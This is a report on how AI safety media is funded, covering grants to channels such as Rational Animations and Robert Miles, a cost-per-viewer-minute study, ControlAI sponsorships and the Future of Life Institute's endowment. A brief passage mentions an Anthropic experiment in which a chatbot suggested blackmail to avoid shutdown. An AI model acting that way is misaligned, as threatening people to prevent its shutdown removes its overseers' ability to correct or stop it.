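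Miles also takes payments from viewers through the membership site Patreon, and a grants database would not record them. In the same comparison, Abramovitch estimated the total cost of making the channel's videos at $1 million by assuming $100,000 a year for ten years. If that is roughly right, the documented grants covered less than a third of the cost, and the rest came from viewers, other income or Miles working for less than he could have earned elsewhere.

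The nonprofit 80,000 Hours produces the channel *AI in Context* itself and employs its presenter, Aric Floyd. The channel's first large video presented *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI develops very quickly and may end in catastrophe. Floyd told Abramovitch that 80,000 Hours had spent $50,750 directly on the video and about $75,200 on staff time. The total was about $126,000, of which 60 per cent was salaries. The staff figure is less certain, and valuing the hours differently could change the total by tens of thousands of dollars.

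The script takes up much of that time. 80,000 Hours' *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team*, which advertised for a contractor to write alongside Floyd, described the number of scripts the organisation could write as its main bottleneck. It offered $30 to $60 an hour for three or four hours a day, over three or four weeks in each quarter. On a five-day week that is at most about $4,800 a quarter, which is small compared with the cost of a single video.

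80,000 Hours decided to make the *AI in Context* videos and paid its own staff to produce them, so no donor had to select the project from a pool of applications. Donors, of whom Open Philanthropy has long been the largest, support the organisation as a whole, so a search of grants for "AI in Context" could easily miss most of the project's funding.

80,000 Hours also has a position on the subject, since it advises people to take jobs that reduce the risks from AI. In March 2026 *AI in Context* released a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. Floyd had interviewed Soares for five hours, according to a comment under the announcement, *New Video* (2026). An organisation with these views would probably choose such a book without prompting from a donor, and the donor's influence comes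 earlier, when it decides to support such an organisation.

### Podcasts and films

A podcast costs less to make than an animated video, and a successful one can operate without donors. *The Cognitive Revolution*, an interview programme about AI, earns money from sponsors and YouTube. Its host, Nathan Labenz, agreed with Abramovitch's estimate that it had spent about $500,000 over two years, half on production and half on his salary. Abramovitch thought Labenz's time was worth twice his salary, so he raised the estimate to $750,000, which he set against revenue of about $500,000.

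The programme breaks even on the first figure. On the second it is $250,000 short, but only because Abramovitch counts a salary that Labenz did not draw. Either way, Abramovitch writes, it does not need donations. It depends instead on sponsors, and companies that advertise on a podcast about AI may well sell AI products.

Other podcasters do use grants, as NPR did for *Machine Gods*. Some grants are much smaller. A creator who hosts long interviews and also makes short videos commented on Abramovitch's article that a Manifund grant had paid for four weeks of the short videos at $2,000 a week, a total of $8,000 rather than the $24,000 in Abramovitch's spreadsheet. The creator also thought Abramovitch had undercounted viewing minutes by a factor of about ten. Outsiders can easily get the size of a small grant wrong, because a funder may announce a maximum and the creator may draw only part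 of it.

Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who started the nonprofit Palisade Research, features prominently in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from advanced AI. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. Ladish belongs to the same small field as many of the grantees in this section, but his appearance is not evidence that the field's donors paid for the film. Directors interview people who work on their subject, and advocates are usually glad to talk.

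A feature documentary's budget can combine investors' money, a distributor's advance and grants. A foundation's database shows only its own contribution, so calculating the philanthropic share also requires the producers' accounts. Prizes complicate the calculation further, because money from a competition such as FLI's film prize may arrive after the film is finished.

### Training new creators

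Abramovitch's comparison appeared in Manifund's newsletter, with an introduction by Austin Chen, who wrote that Manifund might run a fellowship for content creators at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco. Mox then advertised a paid three-month fellowship for twenty people to make long videos, podcasts or TikTok clips. The advertisement opened with a claim about how many minutes of viewing a dollar could buy. The people promoting the fellowship had therefore also published the evidence for it. They were open about this, and the evidence could still be sound, but a donor might want a second estimate.

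The fellowship did run, but in a smaller and shorter form. Akshyae Singh, a recent graduate who had organised creator campaigns for AI safety groups, started it with Chen as the Frame Fellowship. Its first call for applications, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered ten places for eight weeks, with flights, housing, meals and a stipend. Singh (2026) reports in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that the fellowship ran from January to March 2026 with 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants.

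The call described the programme as "fully funded", but at least one accepted applicant was still raising money on Manifund for travel, accommodation and basic living costs. That appeal lists Manifund, Mox and a group called Explainable as the organisers, and ControlAI among the partners. Singh's retrospective has no budget, so it doesn't show the cost per fellow.

The organisers' one condition on content was that fellows devote 60 per cent of what they made during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Fellows could cover automation at work as well as catastrophe, and the condition did not specify what opinion they should express. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she posts about AI mainly through the subject of jobs. Several other fellows had backgrounds unrelated to AI, including climate campaigning and making videos about novels.

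Singh reports more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views. He also says that 60 per cent of the fellows later received funding, contracts or partnerships from organisations such as FLI, ControlAI and Seismic, a foundation that does marketing for AI safety. Seismic hired one fellow, Mateus De Sousa, to work on content strategy, and FLI funded him to continue full-time for a year. Gaëtan Selle, who had made the French videos for Open Philanthropy, was also a fellow.

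For creators, a large part of the attraction is an introduction to the field's funders, which might change a career in a way that an eight-week stipend doesn't. It also gives fellows a reason to stay on good terms with these organisations, which no rule about content would capture. Some fellows did much more than make videos. Michael Trazzi organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which Singh counts among the programme's successes.

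The second cohort moved closer to public relations. Its 14 fellows had a ten-week programme from 7 September to 15 November 2026. Singh had invited AI safety organisations to join an "Amplifier" track, in which Frame would place fellows with them to "amplify your messages". According to *Meet the Fellows*, six of the 14 planned to work with a named organisation. One would make videos for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and another would help MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, attract applicants.

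A third was an investigative journalist with decades of experience at outlets including *The New York Times* and PBS. He planned to make videos about the accountability of AI companies with The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on that issue. He might report the same facts he would have reported for a newspaper. But unlike a newspaper, the nonprofit has campaigners who might be disappointed by a story favorable to an AI company, so his audience would need to know he was working with it.

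*Find funding fast*, from Manifund's newsletter, traces the idea for Frame to the writer's marvelling at how cost-effective AI safety videos were and thinking that there should be "something like MATS, but for TikTok creators". Singh now wants to train more than 120 creators within a year. He also wants Frame to become the first place AI safety organisations go when they want to reach a large audience, which would make it an agency as well as a school.

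The magazine *Asterisk* asked for donations to its AI blogging fellowship on Manifund, including $40,000 for a contractor to develop and run it and $30,000 for stipends. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the organisers' earlier programmes and continued to do so, but they wanted other donors as well so that neither they nor the fellows would be "too closely associated with any one organization or perspective". A few individuals could supply these sums, but not the larger amounts that an animation studio needs.

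### Payments by recipient

The third row of the table includes the amounts in the first two, and the grants to Kurzgesagt and Should We Studio also paid for videos on subjects other than AI.

| Recipient | Payer | Amount | Years | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | $2,780,355 | 2021–2024 | Project grants for animation |
| Rational Animations | FTX Future Fund | $400,000 | 2022 | Grant |
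| Rational Animations | All grantmakers | $4,395,132 | Up to 2025 | Grants |
| Kurzgesagt | Open Philanthropy | About $7.3 million | 2021–2023 | Three contracts |
| Should We Studio | Open Philanthropy | $2,565,000 | 2022–2023 | Project grant, then exit grant |
| Robert Miles | Long-Term Future Fund | About $300,000 | Three years | Grants |
| *AI in Context*, first large video | 80,000 Hours | About $126,000 | 2025 | Internal budget, including staff time |
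| *The Cognitive Revolution* | Sponsors and YouTube | About $500,000 | Two years | Earned revenue |

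## What a grant buys, and how funded channels differ from self-supporting creators

Rational Animations has received about $4.4 million in grants, and *AI in Context* spent about $126,000 on its first large video. A donor choosing between them would also want to know how many people watched, for how long, and whether the videos did any good. Marcus Abramovitch tried to estimate this in the comparison of AI safety channels that he and Austin Chen published in September 2025. He wanted donors to have public estimates of what a dollar achieves, like those GiveWell provides for global health. He began with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to get. Chen wrote that "it's good to have some made-up numbers", acknowledging that the results were imprecise.

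### How the study scored a channel

The study's basic unit is the viewer-minute, which is one minute of a video watched by one person. Abramovitch adjusts it for quality by multiplying six numbers:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message

The first three give the raw minutes. Abramovitch wrote a program to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that the average viewer watched 33 per cent of a video unless the creator sent him better data.

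The other three are judgements. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and usually falls between 1 and 10, though he would go as high as a billion for an audience of only the US president. Fidelity covers how well the message gets across and how important it is, relative to the average Robert Miles video. If four minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles, its fidelity is a quarter. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the scorer most wants viewers to hear.

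Abramovitch then divides the total by the cost. He values unpaid work at the creator's market rate, so that forgoing a salary doesn't make a channel look cheaper. He also subtracts advertising and sponsorship income from the cost, which greatly raises the scores of channels that earn money. For *The Cognitive Revolution*, this cuts the cost by two-thirds, to $250,000, and triples the score. If he had used the salary its host actually drew, the net cost would have been zero and the score infinite. He admits that the programme "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

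Abramovitch estimated, for example, that Miles's channel had 31.6 million viewer-minutes and cost $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave the audience a score of 12, and fidelity is 1 by definition. With an alignment score of 1, the maximum, multiplying these figures gives about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

The 12 came partly from Miles's fame among about 50 people Abramovitch had asked about AI safety communicators, most of them at Mox or a social event. Three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles. This is good evidence that he has influenced people around Mox, but weaker evidence about his average viewer.

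Miles corrected the other figures in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the study is subtitled *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. His own channel had 46.4 million viewer-minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a separate computing channel. He also doubted that his funding could have reached $1 million. He got a figure of about $300,000 from an AI research tool, though the tool may have used the same public records as Abramovitch. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up.

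Counting all the minutes and using the $1 million cost raises Miles's score from 379 to about 1,700. Using the $300,000 cost instead raises it to about 5,700. Neither cost includes what Computerphile spent. The highest score is fifteen times the lowest, even with the 12 left unchanged.

### The comparison with advertising

Abramovitch concluded that good AI safety channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. He compared this with buying attention directly. Promoting a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for a view of about 15 seconds, so a dollar buys a little over 8 minutes. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million, a price also reported in the trade newsletter Influence Weekly, and reached 120 million people, which works out to 7.5 minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average income of about $6 an hour to watch would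 buy 10 minutes per dollar.

This arithmetic is right, but it compares 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes with 8 unadjusted minutes for advertising. A fairer comparison uses raw minutes for both. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* put AI safety videos at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, apparently before any adjustment, which is still about 15 times what advertising buys.

The alternative is to adjust both figures. Abramovitch tripled the Super Bowl figure to 24 because American viewers are richer and more influential than the average person. But when he defended his audience scores in the comments, he suggested using income as a rough guide, which would give the average American a score of about 7. At that rate the Super Bowl produces about 52 adjusted minutes per dollar, and the good channels are only three to six times better. The channels are probably still better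 value, since a 30-second advertisement can't explain much and producing it costs extra.

### What the corrections changed

Michael Trazzi, who hosts the interview podcast *The Inside View* and posts short clips on TikTok, found the largest error. He disputed both his viewing time and the size of his Manifund grant, and his two corrections raised his TikTok account's score from 18 minutes per dollar to 389.

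Abramovitch disputed that the cost was only $8,000. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks at a stated rate of $2,000 a week, so under the study's rules his time counted as a $26,000 cost, whether or not anyone paid for it. Trazzi did not dispute this and recalculated using 4.15 million minutes, which gave 160 minutes per dollar. He called the 389 figure quality-adjusted, but it seems to be unadjusted, like the 160, because he compared both with the same figure of 18.

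They still disagreed about quality. Abramovitch gave the TikTok clips an overall weight of 0.1, which reduces 160 to 16, while Trazzi's weight of about 1 leaves the figure at roughly 160. Abramovitch thought that clips of other people's podcasts conveyed a message badly. Trazzi answered that most of the viewing came from clips several minutes long and that 61 per cent of his audience was over 35. But he halved his fidelity score after the researcher Neel Nanda objected that people on TikTok mostly scroll past.

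Abramovitch had earlier criticised Trazzi's request for money on Manifund as an example of wasteful spending in the field. He denied choosing weights to make Trazzi look worse, and agreed that it was good to keep evaluators separate from the projects they judge.

Podcasts had the opposite problem. The study credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast itself. Three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war accounted for around 12 million of the rest. The study also assumed that people watch 33 per cent of a podcast, which Trazzi thought was far too high because his own most popular episodes averaged 12 per cent. At 12 per cent, the study's podcast estimates would be nearly three times too high. This would not affect the figures for *The Cognitive Revolution*,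 whose host had sent real data.

Some podcasts also buy views through advertising, which could badly distort the results where Abramovitch estimated watch time. He saw no problem, because the costs include promotion. But suppose the host of a 90-minute podcast pays 3 cents per view and the viewers leave after 15 seconds. The study's method would credit each viewer with 30 minutes, or 1,000 minutes per dollar, when the actual figure is about 8 minutes per dollar.

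Michael Dickens, another commenter, objected to counting minutes at all. He suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first, so he ranked the channels again by views per dollar. He also calculated a combined score, the geometric mean of views per dollar and minutes per dollar, each relative to the average channel. The table gives his results for eight of the ten channels, which he calculated before the data was corrected.

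| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Trazzi on TikTok | 217 | 0.85 |
| *AI in Context* | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.02 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 0.06 |

With 1 million views instead of 17 million, the Future of Life Institute's podcast would drop from 35 views per dollar to about 2.

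*AI in Context* and AI Species, a channel run by Drew Spartz, do well on both of Dickens's measures. Rational Animations does poorly on both and also came eighth in the original ranking, mainly because it had spent more than all the other channels combined. These results are fairly reliable, although the one for *AI in Context* depends on a single hit video, and Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, warned that the next video would probably do worse. The host of *Doom Debates* thought the method was unfair to young channels because most of his own channel's value lay in the chance that it would grow.

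The study's claim that short videos are poor value for money is much weaker. Jeff Kaufman, also in the comments, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The formula ranks the hour-long video higher, by 240 million minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch wasn't sure which he preferred, but he would choose 5 or 6 million people watching the hour-long video over 100 million watching the short one. In the end, he made only "a very weak claim" for videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

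A donor who backs a newcomer will probably get less than 150 minutes per dollar, because the study covers only channels that survived and leaves out creators who took a grant and soon quit. Abramovitch also measured the average return on all the money a channel had spent, but a donor needs to know what the next $50,000 would add.

### Minutes and results

One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting bed nets handed out rather than people who avoid malaria. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, illustrated the same objection with a May 2025 video from Siliconversations, a small channel. The video urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI using a tool made by ControlAI, and it led to at least 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5 per cent. The video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had 1.4 million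 views. According to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations, it produced far fewer emails, and even 2,000 would have been a rate of only 0.14 per cent.

Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations spent the whole video asking for emails. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who act, but saw that this would undervalue a video that starts someone on a years-long career change. Open Philanthropy was paying for something closer to that when it funded Rational Animations.

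Surveys are another option. The Existential Risk Observatory works mostly through newspapers and magazines. Its founder reported in the discussion that, on average, 22 per cent of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing its material. The group estimated its yield at 254 minutes per dollar, but its founder thought the audience figures behind that estimate were probably too high.

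### Paying for agreement

The alignment factor raises the most serious problem for independence. Abramovitch gives the example of a funder who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and values a call to pause AI half as much. For that funder, a video calling for a pause scores 0.5. A video calling for AI to go as fast as possible scores −1, so it counts as doing more damage the more people watch it.

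Suppose a presenter spends a year studying the evidence and makes two equally good and popular videos. The first concludes that AI could well cause human extinction, and the second that this is very unlikely. A funder who is sure of the first conclusion might score the first video 0.9 and the second −0.4. If the funder chose grants by this formula, the presenter would keep the money only as long as the research kept supporting the funder's view, and the funder would never have to ask for a change to a script.

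The formula also leaves out accuracy. Fidelity measures how well the intended message reaches the viewer, so a video that makes a false claim clearly and memorably could score highly. Trazzi had included accuracy in a list of criteria that he drew up shortly before the study appeared and shared with Abramovitch.

In Abramovitch's defence, donors with a cause have always preferred work that agrees with them, and he records that preference in a public spreadsheet, while other grantmakers may apply it without writing it down. He calls the alignment score perhaps the most subjective of the factors and invites readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values. A funder who wanted to reward clear, popular work whatever its conclusion could enter 1 for everybody. Trazzi entered 1 for his own YouTube channel, reasoning that what he posts is by definition what he believes. Abramovitch also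 said that the study should not cause large shifts in funding, and it doesn't show that any grantmaker has used the score to reject anyone.

### What other kinds of income reward

Someone who applies for a grant has to persuade a few people before making anything. In Manifund's *Videos covering AI news and politics*, the applicant promises to challenge the idea that AI's course is inevitable, argue that an international treaty is feasible and encourage viewers to contact lawmakers. The applicant probably holds these views sincerely, but a creator who began to doubt the treaty's feasibility halfway through a grant might find the next application harder to write.

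Grants also pay for work that advertising could not support. In a comment on Abramovitch's study, Spartz put YouTube's advertising rates at $3 to $10 per thousand views and said he had earned about $4 per thousand on his shortest video and $7 on his longest. He valued everything spent on AI Species at $200,000, half of it his own time. At the rates he earned, he would need between 29 and 50 million views to earn that back from advertising. Rational Animations would need at least 600 million views to cover its grants.

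Because advertising pays by the view, it also favours whatever makes people click. Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", it got 10 million views, which would be worth $40,000 to $70,000 at his own rates. He had found the murder detail in Anthropic's paper, but he settled on the more frightening detail because it drew more viewers. Spartz has since moved from industry news towards stories about how AI could take over, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

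Creators who live on grants face some of the same pressure to attract views, since views are also the first term in Abramovitch's formula. But a grantmaker can watch the video and score it lower for a misleading title, whereas advertising income rises with clicks even when the title is misleading.

Spartz estimated that a sponsorship usually brings in 5 to 10 times as much per view as YouTube's own ads, or about $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views. At that rate, 3 to 7 million views would cover his $200,000. A self-supporting channel of this size is therefore likely to depend more on a handful of sponsors than on YouTube's ads. Short videos earn a tenth to a hundredth as much per view from both sources, which helps explain why someone with millions of views on TikTok may still need a grant.

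Sponsors will pay extra for the right audience. Abramovitch mentions Jane Street, a trading firm that spends heavily to reach potential traders through mathematics channels and Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast. Open Philanthropy has a similar reason for paying video makers, since it also wants recruits. But a trading firm has little reason to care what a mathematics presenter concludes about the subject.

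The study left out Patel because Abramovitch thought too few of his videos were about AI safety, though Chen wanted to include him. The finding that creators who earn money are among the most cost-effective therefore rests mainly on AI Species and *The Cognitive Revolution*, and Abramovitch had already subtracted their earnings from their costs. The finding is weak evidence that commercial income makes anyone better at explaining AI.

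Subscriptions spread the risk of losing income most widely. A creator who wants $100,000 a year needs about 1,700 people paying $5 a month, before fees, and losing any one of them makes little difference. But people who pay for a channel about extinction usually do so because they share its outlook, and many might leave if the presenter decided that the danger was small. A presenter could meet with a single donor and persuade them to stay, which would be hard to do with 1,700 subscribers.

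### ControlAI's sponsorships

ControlAI sponsors videos to gain supporters for its campaign, so it is paying to promote an opinion. Besides the *SciShow* episode and the Rational Animations video, it has worked with creators on videos such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", the Siliconversations appeal for emails. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, AI safety advocates have also approached the hosts of *Veritasium*, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on using AI.

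The published accounts of these deals don't include the fees. At the rates Spartz quotes, a sponsor would pay about $54,000 to $126,000, or 3 to 7 cents a view, for a video with the *SciShow* episode's 1.8 million views, though ControlAI may have paid more or less. Those rates are at most about double what YouTube charges to show someone 15 seconds of a promoted video. For that, the sponsor gets a presenter whom viewers already trust and have chosen to watch.

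The terms of funding also seem to vary. YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* distinguishes a sponsorship, where someone finances a video but usually doesn't work their message into it, from a paid placement, where the message is part of the content. The Rational Animations video is closer to a placement, given ControlAI's part in the script. Hank Green, by contrast, did not share his sponsor's central fear, and he pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

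The blog fromjason.xyz criticises Green's AI videos and the groups behind them, and objects to the emphasis on extinction. It points to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal that lists mass unemployment and human rights violations among its concerns but never mentions extinction. A sponsor can shift attention without introducing factual errors by paying for an episode about one danger when nobody is funding episodes about the others. Groups with the opposite message can also pay for attention. Tech Oversight (2026) relays *WIRED*'s reporting that Build American AI has paid lifestyle influencers to promote American AI development.

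A creator who takes money from ControlAI for one video and from a software company for the next doesn't depend on either for long, which is an advantage over living on a single foundation's grant. But a sponsor gets more say over the video it pays for than a foundation giving a grant would.

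## The Future of Life Institute's endowment, media grants and campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on AI risk, like ControlAI, and gives grants, like Coefficient Giving. It has hardly needed to raise money since 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" based on an internet joke.

### How the coins became an endowment

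Buterin had received the coins for free. Shiba Inu's founder, who goes by the alias Ryoshi, said he gave Buterin half of the total supply. Fortune (2021) reported this, along with doubts about how much of Buterin's separate gift for Covid relief in India could be spent on medical supplies. FLI faced the same difficulty, because a coin's quoted price is only what the latest buyers paid, and a holder selling a large part of the supply soon runs out of people willing to pay it.

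ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of FLI's tax filings, lists $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, up from $482,000 the year before. Nearly all of it came from Buterin, whose gift Bordelon (2024) investigated for Politico in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. But FLI also reported losing $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90 million in 2022. Subtracting both losses from the 2021 contributions leaves about $457 million, nearly a third less than the reported value. This is only a rough estimate of what the coins sold for, because some of the losses may have come from other investments that FLI bought with the proceeds.

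FLI held $537.1 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. Its expenses in 2022 were $379 million, 23 times those of 2023, and much of that money seems to have gone to related organisations. One of them was the new Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. The foundation's first tax return, published by the filings database Siviq, lists $162.6 million from a related organisation. If all of that came from FLI, the other $216 million of FLI's 2022 expenses went elsewhere. The foundation had no employees and made one grant, which was $10 million to set up a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

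Lightcone now covers the Future of Life Institute's expenses. The table shows figures in millions of dollars from the institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | 4.9 | 21.1 | 45.2 |
| Total spending | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| Grants to other organisations | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
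| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

In 2025 Lightcone supplied all but $36,821 of the contributions to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In 2024, according to an earlier version of FLI's *Finances*, individual and new donors gave $85,000. The rest of that year's contributions were $21.05 million in investments, and Kindora, a database for grant seekers, lists a Lightcone grant to FLI of exactly that amount. FLI says it continually seeks to diversify its funding, but also that it did little fundraising in either year.

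FLI's own balance sheet showed only $4.3 million at the end of 2025, but the current version of Future of Life Institute's *Finances* explains that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending. In accounting, that phrase usually describes money that a board has set aside and may spend in full, whereas the donor to a true endowment requires the recipient to preserve the capital. FLI is spending quickly by the standards of an endowment. Universities and foundations often spend around 5 per cent a year, while Lightcone's 2025 payments to FLI equalled 31 per cent of Lightcone's holdings at the end of 2022. Investment gains or transfers from related bodies may have replaced some of the money paid out.

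### What an endowment changes

FLI used to depend on annual decisions by outside funders. Open Philanthropy gave it between $100,000 and $250,000 in general support every year from 2017 to 2020. The 2020 grant of $176,000 equaled more than a third of that year's contributions. A grant investigator who disliked FLI's latest film could have recommended against the next grant.

Nobody outside FLI can now withdraw its funding. FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions, so even he could not withdraw his support if he came to dislike the work. FLI is more independent than almost any other organisation in AI risk media, judged by whether funders can instruct it and whether it depends on them for money.

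People who run FLI now have the power to renew its funding. Lightcone's board in 2022 had four members: Max Tegmark, FLI's president; his wife, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark; Anthony Aguirre, now FLI's chief executive; and Jaan Tallinn. All four were also officers or directors of FLI, and Lightcone counted only one of them as independent. Aguirre still sat on both boards in 2025. US tax law provides for "supporting organizations" of this kind, whose boards often overlap with those of the charities they support. If FLI made a misleading film, some of the people responsible for it would also help decide whether to keep funding FLI's films.

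FLI's earlier finance page said that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The current page says that Tallinn has donated in the past, takes part in decisions as one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. The newer wording makes his influence sound more like an ordinary director's, though his role may not have changed.

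FLI publishes its audited accounts and latest tax return, and it has an entry in the European Union's transparency register. Outsiders can use these to check how much it spends and on what broad categories. Auditors don't assess whether a video is fair or a grantee well chosen, but journalists and critics sometimes do. In January 2023 Tegmark posted a statement on the Effective Altruism Forum about FLI's rejection of a grant proposal from the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which is linked to a Swedish newspaper. He also answered questions about his brother, who had published articles in the newspaper. Tegmark said his brother had never received any payment from it.

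A much larger media grant is also connected to Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute's *Improve the News Foundation* (2024) lists $3.25 million in general support for the foundation, which publishes *Verity*, a news site that compares how different sides report a story. The foundation grew out of a research project that Tegmark led at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to its page *What is Verity?*, which calls *Verity* "an independent news organization". Kindora also lists about $8 million in grants from Lightcone to the foundation. The two figures may overlap, because FLI sometimes pays its grants through donor-advised funds or other partners.

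*Verity* covers general news, so the money does not only fund warnings about AI. But the $3.25 million is more than twenty times what FLI gave the Tarbell Center, and it went to an organisation that began with FLI's president, Tegmark. FLI's conflict-of-interest policy may have required him to stay out of the decision, but the other directors were still judging a colleague's project, and no outside donor had to approve their choice.

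### Films, podcasts and prizes

FLI's best-known film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), is a short drama in which tiny drones identify people by their faces and kill them. FLI released a sequel in 2021. Its income in the year it made the original was $2.3 million, so the series began without Buterin's money.

The FLI podcast is cheaper and steadier. In October 2026 it was still publishing weekly interviews, including Future of Life Institute's *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*. Some guests are FLI's allies or employees. Future of Life Institute's *New $4 million grants program!*, a newsletter from August 2024, promotes episodes with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who at the time chaired The Elders, a group campaigning alongside FLI, and with Emilia Javorsky, who directs an FLI programme. Listeners who find these episodes on FLI's podcast can easily see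 that FLI publishes them.

The same newsletter announced a video that FLI helped produce with the YouTube channel Pindex, in which the actor Stephen Fry describes the risks of more powerful AI. FLI called Pindex a partner and didn't give a price. Most viewers would have been more familiar with Fry's voice and the channel's name than with FLI.

FLI has less control over work that wins its prizes. Its Superintelligence Imagined contest advertised five prizes of $10,000 for creative work about the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film *Writing Doom* won a grand prize of $20,000 and had drawn 507,000 views by the time it came up in the comments on Marcus Abramovitch's study. If viewers watched a third of it on average, FLI got about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar of prize money, nearly double Mox's figure for AI safety videos in general.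 But the prize is a poor measure of what the film cost. Michael Trazzi guessed that Shepherd spent less than $20,000 in cash, not counting the value of her time.

FLI also pays people to influence programmes made by others. Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) records a $250,000 grant to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media". It names Romain Vakilitabar as project lead and PopShift, Metagov and RadicalXChange as collaborators. A television writer might attend a workshop paid for by this grant and later add a plot about an AI system that escapes human control. The writer may have received no money and may sincerely like the idea, and the audience would probably never learn of FLI's role.

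### The Digital Media Accelerator

FLI started the Digital Media Accelerator in 2025 to pay creators directly. It invites applications through a public form, so unknown creators can apply without an introduction, whereas Coefficient Giving's staff usually find the grantees.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seeks creators for its Digital Media Accelerator who already have a following or a strong idea for reaching new audiences. It is most interested in people who will cover AI safety regularly. Its examples include a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter explaining safety research, and a short series about jobs on an education channel. Paying an existing education channel lets FLI reach people who did not come looking for warnings about AI.

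FLI makes its own opinion clear in the call. It opens with "AI companies recklessly racing unchecked to build increasingly powerful AI" and says the companies have no way to control what they are building. FLI wants them to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems designed to help people rather than replace them. It asks creators to explain subjects such as loss of control, AI systems with the wrong goals, and the concentration of power in large technology companies. In September 2026, FLI prioritized three topics: the industry's "race-to-replace" and a more "pro-human" path, harms and incidents involving advanced AI, and scenarios in which people lose control of it.

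These instructions set the subject matter and also favour certain conclusions. Suppose an economist with a popular channel proposes six videos on AI and jobs. Her series would fit the first priority well if she expects mass unemployment. If she expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys, the call does not bar her from applying, but she would have trouble describing her series as one about a race to replace people. The Frame Fellowship's condition on content, by contrast, did not favour any conclusion.

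FLI warns applicants that reviews are taking longer than usual, and doesn't say in its call how much successful applicants will receive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month, and that FLI had funded 30 projects. If FLI had spent at that rate for a year, the average project would have received $40,000. According to a commenter on Abramovitch's study, one recipient of FLI money is Siliconversations, the small channel behind the email appeal to politicians.

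Successful applicants must disclose FLI's support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This requirement is vague, since the call doesn't specify whether a line in a video's description is enough. The published terms are even less specific about editorial control and don't establish whether FLI can review drafts or ask for changes. Individual agreements may settle this, but a viewer who learns that FLI paid for a video can't tell from the call whether FLI also approved the script.

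### Advertising and political campaigns

FLI's spending on marketing and communications tripled in 2025, to $5.8 million. In October it launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Early signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The accounts don't show how much of the spending went to each campaign.

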